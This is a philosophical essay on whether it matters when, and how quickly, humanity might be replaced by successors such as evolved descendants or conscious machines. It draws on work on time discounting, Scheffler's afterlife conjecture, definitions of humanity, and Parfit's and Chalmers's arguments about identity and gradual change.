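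### The case for temporal neutrality

Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit all rejected pure time preference and accepted temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a good or harm does not in itself affect how much it counts. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, agreed. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that people's place in time does not make them more deserving or their needs more pressing. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The results of Coleman and DeSteno's imagination exercise give his explanation some support.

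Discounting at a constant rate also has consequences that almost nobody accepts. At 0.1% a year, one death today outweighs a billion deaths 21,000 years from now. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), even Lloyd, who defends a kind of time preference, finds results like this extremely implausible.

Someone who accepts temporal neutrality can still reject Lenman's view that the date of a replacement is impersonally unimportant. If humans would produce more value than their successors, a later replacement gives humans more time and so increases the total value.

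### Caring more about closer relatives

Mogensen thinks Caney's argument overlooks a legitimate reason to care less about distant generations. He cares more about his wife than about other people, but doesn't think she has a higher moral status. Similarly, parents may favour their children over strangers, and perhaps their grandchildren to a lesser degree. If partiality keeps declining as people become more distantly related to us, we could justifiably give each generation less weight than the one before. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship".

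One of two objections Parfit had already raised is that family ties make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so seem much stronger if the one is your own child.

Parfit's other objection is that kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant discount rate would eventually break this rule. Mogensen accepts that the rate must fall over time, even though a changing rate can lead later generations to reverse earlier plans. He thinks such reversals aren't irrational, because later generations are different people with different families.

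Mogensen also uses the comparison with living strangers to limit the discount. At 1.5% a year, the well-being of people in 500 years would have 1/1,710 the weight of present people's well-being. To justify this discount by kinship, you would have to value a benefit to one member of your own group more than the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers. He considers that excessive and suggests the weight should probably never fall below 1/500.

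Kinship gives each of us a reason to discount the well-being of our own descendants, but no reason to care more about unrelated strangers who live sooner than about those who live later. Mogensen answers that humanity can have reasons as a group that its members lack individually. In his example, a stranger and the children of two mothers are drowning, and the mothers can rescue two of the three by working together. Together they have most reason to save both children, even though neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, he suggests, everyone now alive can have a shared reason to care most about the next generation, which consists of our children.

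Kinship could give us a reason to worry more about a replacement this century than about one in ten million years. But with a minimum weight of 1/500, we would still care a great deal about the remote future. Without discounting, the sudden, remote replacement loses 198 million units if civilisation lasts a billion years. At 1/500 of their full weight, these still count for nearly 400,000 units, or 4,000 times what humanity produces in a century. Kinship also doesn't explain why ten million years should feel different from a thousand. At 1.5% a year, the weight would reach the minimum after about 420 years, after which a later date would make no difference.

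The idea is also hard to apply to replacement. Partiality to your own child is a reason to help a child you have or will have, but it isn't clearly a reason to have a child instead of letting an unrelated being exist. Replacement without killing involves this second kind of choice. Successors might also be kin, since Mogensen uses the word for any family relationships that give people reason to be partial, and he doesn't require them to be genetic. People who raised artificial children might love them as much as any others.

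Reasons of kinship also depend on who has them. If a sudden replacement begins in ten million years, the people alive then will be as close to their generation's children as we are to ours, and they will have the same reason to mind being replaced as we would have this century. Kinship might make it fitting for us to mind the earlier replacement more, but it cannot make that replacement a worse outcome.

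### Does nearness matter in itself?

Lloyd makes a stronger claim, that nearness in time itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missiles who can deactivate only one. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked think she should stop the first. A constant discount rate would have to be at least 0.26% a year to give that answer.

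Lloyd suggests that people who are close in time share a special relationship, like that between friends or fellow citizens, because they can influence, and so may have to worry about, many of the same future events. But it is hard to say how strong this relationship is, because if time has no end, people alive today and people in ten million years both have an unlimited future they can influence. Lloyd admits he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also appeal to overlapping concern, along with equality, special duties and the fact that the existence of future people is not settled. They conclude that concern for future well-being should decline with time.

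Lloyd's claim is about what people ought to do, so it could be true even if a death counts as equally bad whenever it happens. He also thinks our duties to people in the distant future never fall below some minimum, because we owe something even to complete strangers.

Giving more weight to the near future does not in itself favour humans over successors, because successors who live in the next century would be just as near to us as the humans who would have lived in their place. It makes early replacement look worse only if the successors would live worse lives, and it is a reason to replace humanity sooner if they would live better ones.

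## If humanity must end one day, why should it matter when?

Humanity will end eventually, even if nothing replaces it. Handfield explains that the stars will one day burn out, leaving the universe too cold and with too little usable energy for anything to live. Preventing extinction this century therefore means postponing it, and we can ask what the delay achieves.

### Lenman's argument

From an impersonal point of view, Lenman thinks, nothing is gained. His argument runs roughly as follows:

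1. Humanity is certain to die out.
2. Whenever that happens, some generation will be the last, and its projects will come to a premature end.
3. This misfortune is about equally bad whichever generation suffers it.
4. Human history has no plot or proper length that an early end would spoil.
5. So, impersonally, it doesn't matter when humanity dies out.

The fourth premise rules out comparing early human extinction to a person dying young. Lenman says that today will turn out to have been our species' childhood if humans last for countless millennia, but will look like its old age if we disappear tomorrow. Unless history has a goal, a species' "childhood" is just the early part of its existence, however long the species lasts.

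Handfield agrees that a long history is not better in itself. He imagines a population the size of New York's that lasts a short time, and one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. Each person in one population has a counterpart in the other whose life is exactly as good. He sees no reason to prefer either history. The participants in Coleman and colleagues' survey faced much the same choice and preferred the longer history.

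But Handfield's example keeps the number of lives the same, while postponing extinction normally adds lives. Lenman's argument therefore needs another premise, that extra generations don't make the world better. The certainty of extinction can't replace that premise. Each of us is certain to die, but dying at thirty is usually worse than dying at eighty because it means losing fifty years of life.

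Fanciullo, in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, points out that if humanity had ended in 1900, the world would have lost all the good in the lives lived since. Anyone who accepts the total view will count that as a loss. Lenman could reply by adopting Roberts's view that the world is no worse when happy people never come to exist. But that view would support Lenman's conclusion even if humanity could last forever.

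Handfield gives a reason for delay that even Roberts could accept. Postponing extinction benefits the people who would otherwise have been the last generation. Some later generation will be last instead, but its members would not have existed without the delay, so the delay doesn't make them worse off. At any date, then, waiting benefits some people and harms no one, provided the extra lives are worth living.

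Lenman accepts that people have reasons of this sort, which he calls "generation-centred". He compares the prospect of imminent extinction to finding out that you can't have the children you had planned on. But other considerations can outweigh such reasons. He thinks it would be wrong to bring many people into the world knowing they would suffer, merely so that we had someone to succeed us.

### Scheffler's two scenarios

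Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, examines how much our lives depend on the people who come after us. By "the afterlife" he means the continued existence of other people after we die. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent, and that few people would try to calculate whether the end of all suffering made up for the end of all happiness.

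Scheffler also expects people to lose interest in much of what they do. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of the people it would help have not been born. Political reform and new construction would seem less worthwhile for similar reasons.

The asteroid also kills everyone's surviving friends and family, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no one has been born for over twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a natural life, as in the sudden and soon case, but without successors. In the novel, people grow so apathetic that the government opens pornography shops to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler himself claims only that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities,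 see less reason to pursue them and care less about how they turned out. He calls this the "afterlife conjecture".

Scheffler doubts that shock at the news fully explains these people's reaction, because he thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack the same confidence from the start. Fear of an old age with nobody to look after them might also explain the reaction. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, observes that characters in James's novel hoard goods because of this fear, which contributes to the collapse of their society. Scheffler replies that infertility would still seem catastrophic even if robots could keep the last humans comfortable.

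So far this is a claim about our attitudes, which can be mistaken. To find out what we believe about value, Scheffler imagines a drug that makes people falsely believe humanity will survive. It would restore their enthusiasm, but he thinks most of us would regard that enthusiasm as misplaced. If so, we believe that the value of our activities depends on whether people really will exist later. Scheffler concedes that this belief could be false. He finds it hard to deny for cancer research, but he is less sure about a historian's work on the Bulgarian army.

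He also allows that people in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain, and that friendship would still be important to them. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who wrote replies to the lectures, think much more would keep its value. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, reports Frankfurt's view that making art would remain worthwhile for its own sake and Wolf's suggestion that personal relationships might matter even more. Altshuler has doubts about art, because finishing a work takes a lot of effort and artists might not keep going without the prospect of an audience. He says the two sides disagree mostly about how many activities would keep their value, and how much of it.

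### Do future people matter more to us than we do?

Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, but we don't treat this as a crisis. If everyone became infertile, there would be a global crisis, even though nobody would die sooner. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. Mogensen similarly observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, and that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them.

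Hiller thinks Scheffler's conclusion rests on a fallacy. In the infertile world, everyone alive will die and nobody will come after them. That combination may be catastrophic, but we can't infer from this which half is worse. Hiller gives the analogy of a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples would do little harm as long as the oranges remained, but losing the oranges as well would be fatal. It doesn't follow that oranges are more valuable than apples, because the traveller could have lost the oranges first.

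A fairer test would offer a choice. People could live normal lives and have descendants, or everyone now alive could live for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted, with no descendants. Hiller suspects that many people would choose the second. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's book for Boston Review, suggests a similar test, in which you can rescue everyone you love from a prison that is about to be bombed, but only if humanity ends after they have died natural deaths. He adds that we learn to love people as beings who will die, but don't think of our species as having a familiar lifespan. That could explain why the end of humanity shocks us more than the deaths of people we love, even if we care about it less.

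These objections seem right, but they only show that Scheffler was wrong to say "more". To learn whether the date of extinction matters to us, we need to compare two worlds in which everyone now alive dies at the usual age, but only one of which has later generations. The infertile world and our own differ in this way. If Scheffler has predicted our reactions correctly, an early end matters a great deal to us, whether or not it matters more than our own deaths.

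Wolf and Frankfurt also question whether the scenarios reveal concern for other people. If your projects would lose their point without later generations, you have a self-interested reason to want those generations to exist. Scheffler replies that it matters little whether we call this egoism. But, as Johnston points out, this self-interested reason might extend to only a few generations. Someone with no other reason to care could be content with a disaster in a thousand years.

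### Alvy Singer's homework

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. His doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. Audiences laugh, but Scheffler's argument suggests that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his death. It isn't obvious why a longer delay should make a difference.

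Scheffler answers that we need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after our deaths, but not forever. He isn't sure that we have a reason for requiring that much and no more. He suspects that we judge what matters on a much smaller timescale than billions of years and don't know how to relate the two scales.

This may well be why people are calm, but it does not show that they should be. If we ignore the end of the universe only because we can't grasp it, Alvy might be the only one who understands the problem.

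Scheffler says he is open to suggestions about why the timing matters, and his own examples provide a reason. Suppose researchers found a cure for cancer in 2200 and doctors used it for the next million years. That would achieve practically everything today's researchers could want from a cure, since none of them hopes to help an infinite number of patients. Likewise, a novelist may want readers for centuries without needing them forever. Handfield similarly assumes that other people must continue our projects for a substantial but finite time. He remarks that if everyone gave up philosophy shortly after his death, this would threaten his projects more than Plato's.

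On this account, Alvy should do his homework, because nothing he could hope to achieve with it depends on what happens in billions of years. The same reasoning justifies caring more if humanity will end in fifty years than if it will end in ten million years. It gives much less reason to care whether the end comes in ten thousand years or ten million, because most projects need less than ten thousand years. There may be exceptions, such as the project of keeping humanity going for as long as possible.

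### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

In a Ponzi scheme, a swindler pays early investors with the money of later ones, and the scheme collapses when he can't find new investors. Johnston worries that on Scheffler's view the value of human life has the same structure. He considers the condition that human beings can live valuable lives only if some later human beings do too.

If humanity ends, some generation *N* will be the last. Nobody comes after it, so by this condition its members do not live valuable lives. Only generation *N* comes after generation *N* − 1, so the members of generation *N* − 1 don't live valuable lives either. The same step applies to generation *N* − 2 and so on, back to the first humans. Unless humanity lasts forever, the condition implies that nobody has ever lived a valuable life. Johnston once heard a version of this at a dinner party, where a mother announced that nobody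 can flourish unless their children do. Since every family line will have a last member, her claim implies that no one has ever flourished.

Scheffler accepts that there will be a last generation, so he needs to reject the condition. Johnston isn't sure that Scheffler ever held it. Scheffler says that we need humanity to have a future for "the very idea that things matter" to remain secure. Even if this means that nothing matters without a future, it applies only to the last generation, because generation *N* − 1 has a future, though a short one. But Johnston doubts that Scheffler can require only that humanity have a future, whatever that future is like. A future in which Mafia-like families fought over the galaxy, or in which people did nothing but take part in reality shows, would demoralise Johnston at least as much as no future at all.

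Scheffler could grant that the future must have something good in it and still avoid the collapse. Johnston's argument starts from the claim that the last generation's lives have no value. Scheffler can deny this, because he accepts that friendship and relief from pain would still matter in an infertile world. A doctor in generation *N* − 1 who invented a better painkiller would then be doing something worthwhile for generation *N*, so the argument would fail at its first step. Scheffler would have to weaken his remark about the very idea that things matter, but he could still claim that many activities would lose much of their value.

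Johnston's own solution is that a great deal of value, such as people's enjoyment of food, music and conversation, doesn't depend on the future at all. He thinks even the last humans could be thankful for the good things people have had. But he agrees with Scheffler that many long-term plans presuppose a human future.

The two kinds of value can be combined in a model of Handfield's:

*w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*) = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*)

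Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the well-being of generation *i*. It consists of private goods *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, which that generation produces and enjoys for itself, and shared goods *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, which it gains when later generations carry on its projects. The shared goods depend on *n*, the total number of generations.

Suppose each generation gets 60 units of well-being from private goods and 4 more from each of the ten generations that follow it. A generation with at least ten successors then has a well-being of 100. The last generation has 60, the one before it has 64, and so on, so well-being falls gradually from 100 to 60. The last ten generations lose a total of 220 units because they have too few successors. If each generation lasts 25 years, these losses all occur in the final 250 years.

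The model supports part of Lenman's argument. The loss from being near the end is 220 units whether humanity dies out soon or in ten million years. But each generation we add before the end raises total well-being by 100 units, which Lenman leaves out.

### Wanting humanity to last without wanting heirs

In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) argues that people can have good reasons to want humanity to survive even if they don't care about their own legacy. He mainly criticizes Scheffler, but he says the criticism also applies to Lenman's claim that extinction is bad only from the standpoint of a particular generation.

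Cholbi considers people who, as the philosopher Galen Strawson says of himself, have little sense of being a self that existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. They don't think of their lives as stories, so they don't need later generations to give those stories a satisfying ending. They could still regret extinction because it leaves less time for people to live good lives. To them, time is just a medium in which good things can happen, and no moment matters more than another.

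This reason to want humanity to last depends on how well later people would live. If their lives would be miserable, it becomes a reason to want an earlier end. Handfield thinks people's lives will eventually become miserable. The Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years, and Earth will become too hot for life millions of years before that. Even if humans move to other stars, they will eventually run out of habitable places. The people alive then may want descendants to carry on their work, though it would be kinder not to have any.

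Cholbi's reason also doesn't require the good lives to be human, so successors who produced as much well-being as humans would satisfy it.

### Could successors carry on our projects?

In a replacement, unlike in Scheffler's scenarios, somebody is still around to read the books. In a footnote, Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing suddenly just as humans are about to die out. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history was related to ours. He doubts that it would seem as good to us as human survival. People like to imagine a future in which they would still feel at home, and he doubts that a world of nonhuman persons would give them that comfort.

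Handfield is more willing to accept nonhuman heirs. In his model, continuity of culture is what matters. He says that later achievements need not come from our biological species, but they do need a connection with us. If unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to achieve everything we hope our descendants will, it would not benefit us.

Successors could contribute more to some projects than to others. Machines shaped by human culture could read our novels and finish our proofs. They would have no use for a cure for cancer, although it would help the humans still alive during the replacement. A tradition of Cajun cooking would be hard to continue if nobody ate. People who had worked for their nation's survival would probably feel that they had failed, unless they came to regard the machines as compatriots.

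Heirs may also change a project without ruining it. Altshuler draws on Simone de Beauvoir, who thought of everything we make as a "point of departure" that other people are free to build on or ignore. If she is right, successors could still give our philosophers' work a point even if they rejected it after studying it carefully. But Beauvoir requires the people who take up our projects to be free, so successors built to repeat our philosophy forever could not do this.

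Altshuler thinks, however, that if strangers from another culture replaced ours altogether, it would look very much like Scheffler's doomsday. He cites the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, who argued in 1961 that nuclear war would rob life of meaning by destroying everything people hoped to leave behind. Morgenthau did not consider whether it would be any better if settlers from elsewhere eventually moved into the empty United States.

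So whether the date of a replacement matters to us depends on how far the successors would take up our projects. If they would do so as well as later humans would, we have no reason of this kind to prefer a later date. If they would take up none of them, a sudden replacement this century would be as bad for our projects as extinction. For an intermediate case, suppose that each generation of successors contributes half as much as a human generation would, or 2 units instead of 4. The last human generation then loses 20 units, the one before it loses 18, and so on, for a total of 110. If the replacement happens in ten million years, none of that loss falls on us.

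Handfield also describes a case in which later generations live very well but destroy what earlier ones cared about. The earlier generations might wish their descendants would never exist, while an impartial observer would be glad they existed. He thinks this is unlikely among humans, because values don't usually change so sharply from one generation to the next. Values might change that sharply if humanity were replaced suddenly.

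### Worse for us, or worse?

If a replacement cuts our projects short, we bear the loss, but an impartial observer would count it too. Handfield notes that anyone minimally benevolent would want other people's projects to flourish. An assessment of how bad the outcome is should therefore include the 110 units.

Like reasons of kinship, Lenman's generation-centred reasons can justify our dreading a near replacement more than a distant one, but they don't make it a worse outcome. A sudden replacement causes a loss of 110 units whether it happens now or in ten million years, and its date only determines who bears that loss.

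Whether the duration of the change matters depends on how tiny differences between generations affect people's projects. Suppose the change takes ten million years, or 400,000 generations, and ends with the same successors. Each generation's next ten successors will be almost exactly like it. If their contribution to its projects falls in proportion to how much they have changed, each generation loses about 0.000275 units on average, which again comes to 110 in total. But tiny differences may have no effect. A scientist who differs imperceptibly from her great-grandmother can presumably carry on the family's research just as well. In that case no generation loses anything in the slow replacement, and gradual change is better for people's projects.

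This advantage is modest, though, since 110 units is only slightly more than the well-being of a single generation. If the successors' lives were 1% worse than human lives, the loss over 400,000 generations would be 400,000 units.

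## Does a gradual change preserve humanity where a sudden one ends it?

Arguments about when humanity should end assume that a replacement would end it. Someone who is calm about slow replacement might object that humanity will still exist in ten million years in an altered form, much as a child still exists in the adult she becomes, whereas a sudden replacement would destroy humanity and put something else in its place. If so, a slow replacement involves no loss of humanity, and speed matters a great deal. Whether this is right depends on what humanity is and how much it can change before it no longer exists.

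### Three definitions of humanity

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns compares several definitions in *‘Humanity’*. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He added that our species might evolve or modify itself until its members could no longer interbreed with people like us, and that this need not be a catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "humanity" for human beings because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants the word to include them.

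If humans died out and octopuses later became highly intelligent, the octopuses would be humanity under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, but not under Ord's, because we wouldn't have given rise to them. An AI that makes paperclips forever also fits Bostrom's definition, since it is intelligent and comes from Earth, though he would call the outcome a catastrophe. It fits Ord's only if it responds to moral reasons.

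Finneron-Burns rejects both definitions. For her, humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. If a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, she thinks *Homo sapiens* would survive but humanity would not. The requirement of human bodies rules out machines. She grants that conscious machines might make discoveries, enjoy art and live longer and more pleasantly than we do, but on her account a world of such machines without humans is no better than extinction. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why bodies matter. It makes no difference from a cosmic point of view which species does science or makes music, but it may matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with other humans.

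In a footnote, she presumes that if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species of *Homo*, most scholars of existential risk would not think humanity had gone extinct or see the change as particularly bad. She takes this to suggest that people don't really care about the species itself.

Her definition doesn't clearly settle this case. In the scientific sense, which covers the whole genus *Homo*, the new species would have human bodies. But elsewhere she uses "human" only for *Homo sapiens*, and in that sense humanity would end no matter how slowly the change happened. Even the wider sense might not cover our descendants in ten million years. The genus *Homo* is less than three million years old, so by then biologists might well put them in a different genus.

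Finneron-Burns also expects a species that evolved from ours to have greater abilities than we do, "due to the way evolution works". Evolution doesn't guarantee this, because natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce. She herself mentions Bostrom's example of humans who evolve to be extremely numerous but unintelligent.

The table shows whether humanity survives, on each definition, if different kinds of successors take our place.

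| Successors | Bostrom | Ord | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants of another species who reason, act morally and live well | Yes | Yes | Only if their bodies count as human |
| Descendants who have lost the ability to reason | No | No | No |
| Conscious machines that we build and that respond to moral reasons | Yes | Yes | No |

These definitions depend on what the successors are like and, in Ord's case, whether they come from us, so the same successors would have the same status under each definition whether the change took a century or ten million years. Anyone who thinks that slow change preserves humanity and sudden change ends it therefore needs a definition that also depends on how the change happens.

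Such a definition has some intuitive support. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlives all its trees as long as new ones grow. If an oak grew wherever a pine died, a pine forest would have only oaks after three hundred years, but many people would call it the same forest because it was never gone. If foresters instead cut down all the pines in one week and planted oaks, people would be more inclined to say that a new forest had replaced the old one.

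### Connectedness and continuity

Philosophers have a more exact way to describe routes, which they developed to explain how a person survives over time. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit starts from direct psychological relations between parts of a life, such as the relation between an experience and a memory of it, or between an intention and the action that carries it out. Two stages of a life have connectedness to the extent that direct relations hold between them, so connectedness comes in degrees. They have continuity, which Parfit defines as all-or-nothing, if an overlapping chain of direct relations joins them and every link is strong enough.

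An old woman may remember nothing about being six. But if she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six, a chain of memories links her to the girl. They have continuity even if hardly anything connects them directly.

Over a normal lifespan, people nearly always keep some psychological connection to their earlier selves. The philosopher David Lewis therefore imagined a much longer life, that of the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. New memories and ambitions gradually replace his old ones until, after 137 years, too few of the old ones remain to matter. Methuselah at 900 has nothing important in common with Methuselah at 100, though he never changed suddenly.

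*Survival and Identity*, a set of course notes on Lewis's theory, explains that he took a person to be the largest possible collection of stages in which every stage is connected to every other. So no person in Methuselah's body lasts more than 137 years. Each 137-year stretch of his life is a different person, and most of these people overlap, though there is room for seven who don't. By contrast, the usual psychological theory of identity allows a future person to be you even if no connectedness remains, according to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001). On that theory, Methuselah is one man who changes completely.

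A lecture republished by Brewminate describes a Methuselah who is cruel and self-absorbed by the age of 500 and has a completely different personality by 600 or 700. An essay in Big Questions Online argues that, in a similar case, the young man should still care what happens to the old one, because ordinary lives are no different in any way that matters. We expect our values to change, and some people have sudden religious or political conversions. Hardly anyone thinks that people about to convert have no reason to care what happens to them afterward. If so, even a sudden change in someone's values needn't end our concern for them.

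Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about your distant future if the reason is that fewer of your present hopes, loves and ideals will survive until then. This differs from pure time preference, which is caring less about the future merely because it is further away. Someone could similarly argue that if our descendants in ten million years have little in common with us, it makes sense to be less upset when they disappear.

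That would be a reason to worry less about the slow cases, but not about a sudden replacement in ten million years, when there would still be people just like us to recognise and mourn.

### From a person to a lineage

We can describe a lineage in the same terms. Two generations are connected to the extent that one has directly passed on things like traits, values and memories to the other. They are continuous if a chain of strongly connected generations joins them. A slow replacement never breaks this chain, but a sudden one may, because so much changes between parents and children. People probably mean this when they say that slow change transforms humanity.

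Continuity by itself preserves very little. In a pseudoextinction, a species disappears by evolving into another, as *Eohippus* did in the line that led to the horse, and continuity holds in every such case. Our own ancestry runs unbroken through ancient fish to single-celled organisms, but nobody would say that those fish have survived because we are here. If our descendants turned into mindless grazing animals by imperceptible steps, the change would be continuous, but someone who had hoped humanity would survive would hardly be satisfied.

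We could follow Lewis and require connectedness as well. Then the fish would not count as having survived, but neither would humanity after ten million years of drift. The lineage would contain many overlapping "humanities", just as Methuselah's body contains many overlapping people. Our humanity would end in the slow case too, though nobody could say when.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a similar problem for people who hope to become posthuman. It argues that they can survive the transformation only if being the same person just means having the right psychological or physical patterns. But if it does, the paper concludes, following Parfit, that survival isn't what matters. Loosening the standard for humanity's survival likewise makes that survival easier to achieve but less worth caring about.

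The comparison between a lineage and a person has two weaknesses. I believe I will have my future self's experiences, and that belief is a large part of why I want to survive, but nobody expects to have her descendants' experiences. A lineage can also lose its connectedness without anyone dying as a result. Each generation consists of separate people whose lives may go well however little they resemble their ancestors.

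Lineages also divide and merge often. Parfit and Lewis discuss at length what happens if one person divides into two, because that would be strange. But lineages merge whenever two parents have a child, and nobody finds it paradoxical when a species splits in two. If one branch of humanity evolved into something else while another stayed as it is, humanity would not have been replaced.

The stages of a person's life never meet, but parents and children spend decades together, and writing can connect people who live thousands of years apart. A student who reads Plato is more closely connected to him than to most people who lived in the centuries between. Connectedness in a lineage therefore needn't decline steadily the way memories do, and it can recover if people rediscover something their grandparents had forgotten.

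### How much remains after many generations

A simple model shows how connectedness declines. Suppose each generation lasts 25 years and keeps a fixed share *r* of the traits that matter from the previous one. After *n* generations, the share that remains is *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. If each generation keeps 95%, only about 1% remains after 90 generations, or 2,250 years. If each keeps 99.9%, the same decline takes about 4,600 generations, or 115,000 years.

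| Share each generation keeps | Generations until 1% remains | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 4 | 100 |
| 95% | 90 | 2,250 |
| 99.9% | 4,600 | 115,000 |
| 99.9988% | 400,000 | 10 million |

In the last row, a generation loses only one trait in about 87,000, far too few for anyone to notice. But every row ends with the same 1% of the original traits, so a slower change doesn't save any more of them. It does keep more of them in the world for longer, which is a reason to prefer it if those traits are valuable.

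Whether a replacement is continuous depends on how much each generation must keep for a link in the chain to be strong enough, which Parfit leaves open. If each must keep at least half, a replacement that takes a century breaks the chain, but one that takes seven generations, or 175 years, does not. If each must keep 90%, the replacement has to take at least 44 generations, or 1,100 years. Taking longer than that doesn't make it more continuous, so continuity can't explain a preference for ten million years over two thousand, though it might explain why a replacement within a century seems worse than one that takes a millennium or two.

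The model assumes that every trait is equally likely to disappear, which is doubtful. Archimedes was alive 2,250 years ago. If each generation since then had kept 95% of what mattered in the one before, we would share only 1% of it with him. Yet we can still follow his proofs and understand why he was proud of them. Perhaps the most important traits last longest. If 40% of what mattered never changed, at least that much would remain however many generations passed. Slow change would then transform humanity without destroying it, and so would a sudden change that kept the same 40%.

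### Running the same change faster

If a slow change preserves something, we can ask whether the same change would preserve it at a higher speed. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks this about a man called Dave. Each month, 1% of Dave's brain is replaced with silicon circuits that work exactly as the old tissue did, until none of the tissue is left after 100 months. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that any one of these steps could end Dave's existence. If 1% seems too much, the steps can be smaller, down to a single neuron. If Dave survives every step, he survives the whole process.

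Now suppose the process takes hours instead of years, then minutes, then seconds. It is hard to see why any of these increases in speed should kill him. At the limit, the circuits replace the whole brain at once. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive the gradual process, but less sure about the instant one. He notes an opponent could say that the intermediate stages are vital to preserving a person's identity. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy from new matter. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards the view that she would survive, while 31% thought she would die.

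*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) argues that speed makes no difference to whether a person survives. It compares procedures that produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom, at different speeds. If the slowest preserves the person and the fastest doesn't, then either there is an exact speed above which the person dies, or the person survives to a lesser degree as the speed rises. An exact cutoff seems arbitrary. If survival comes in degrees, two identical brains could contain different proportions of the original person merely because one took longer to install. Wiley and Koene conclude that either all the procedures preserve the person or none does.

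Someone might object that this is the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although a single grain clearly isn't a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees the two ends differ in that paradox, whereas the dispute about uploading is whether slow and fast procedures differ at all. Their answer also works for humanity if we apply it to the speed of replacement and not to the series of generations. The series of generations does resemble the heap, because humans and their successors clearly differ. But replacements that differ only in speed all end with the same successors.

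Corabi and Schneider object that it would be odd for a mind to jump from a brain to a computer instead of moving there little by little. Wiley and Koene reply that gradual replacement also consists of jumps, since each artificial neuron sits a tiny distance from the one it replaces. Evolution moves in jumps too, because a child either has a new mutation or doesn't. A slow replacement therefore still happens in jumps, though smaller ones than in a sudden replacement.

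Applied to our species, the argument starts with a sequence of changes that leads from humans to their successors over ten million years. The same changes could happen over five million years, then one million, and so on down to a century. If the slow version preserves humanity, and every version ends with the same successors, there seems to be no speed at which humanity would suddenly be lost.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that humanity survives both sudden and gradual replacement or neither. Someone who is certain that a sudden replacement ends humanity can therefore conclude that a gradual one does too. Lewis's theory leads to roughly the same conclusion.

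But there is reason to doubt that it succeeds, because Chalmers's silicon circuits leave Dave's mind exactly as it was, whereas replacing a population changes what its members are like. A closer parallel is his short discussion of people who enhance their minds until they think in a wholly different way. He believes that such a person plausibly survives if the change affects one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. The intermediate stages clearly matter in this case, so the process can go faster but can't skip them.

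A species that changes only through births cannot change much faster without skipping stages. Even if everyone had children at 15 instead of 25, the 400,000 generations of the gradual change would take six million years. A sudden replacement takes only four generations, so it skips nearly all the stages. This makes it more like instant uploading than a faster version of the gradual change, so someone who thinks the gradual change preserves humanity can consistently deny that the sudden one does.

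However, the missing stages make the difference here, not the missing time. Suppose people could make tiny changes to their bodies and brains throughout their lives, and each child began at the stage its parents had reached. To go through 400,000 stages in a century, they would need to complete one about every two hours. There would be no gaps, so anyone who thinks continuity preserves humanity should accept that humanity survives this century as well as it survives ten million years of evolution. In one way it would survive better, since the oldest people at the end could remember being human. If this still looks like the end of humanity, something other than continuity made slow evolution seem harmless.

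One could also reject the comparison with uploading. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind can move to a computer only if it is an abstract object, which could exist in as many copies as a book. He thinks Chalmers's argument fails if a mind is a particular thing, as most theories of personal identity assume. Humanity could be either kind of thing. If it is an abstract pattern, beings on a distant planet who happened to fit the pattern would be humanity too, and neither the speed nor the route of a replacement would matter. If it is a particular thing with a history, the route could matter, as people who distinguish transformation from destruction believe.

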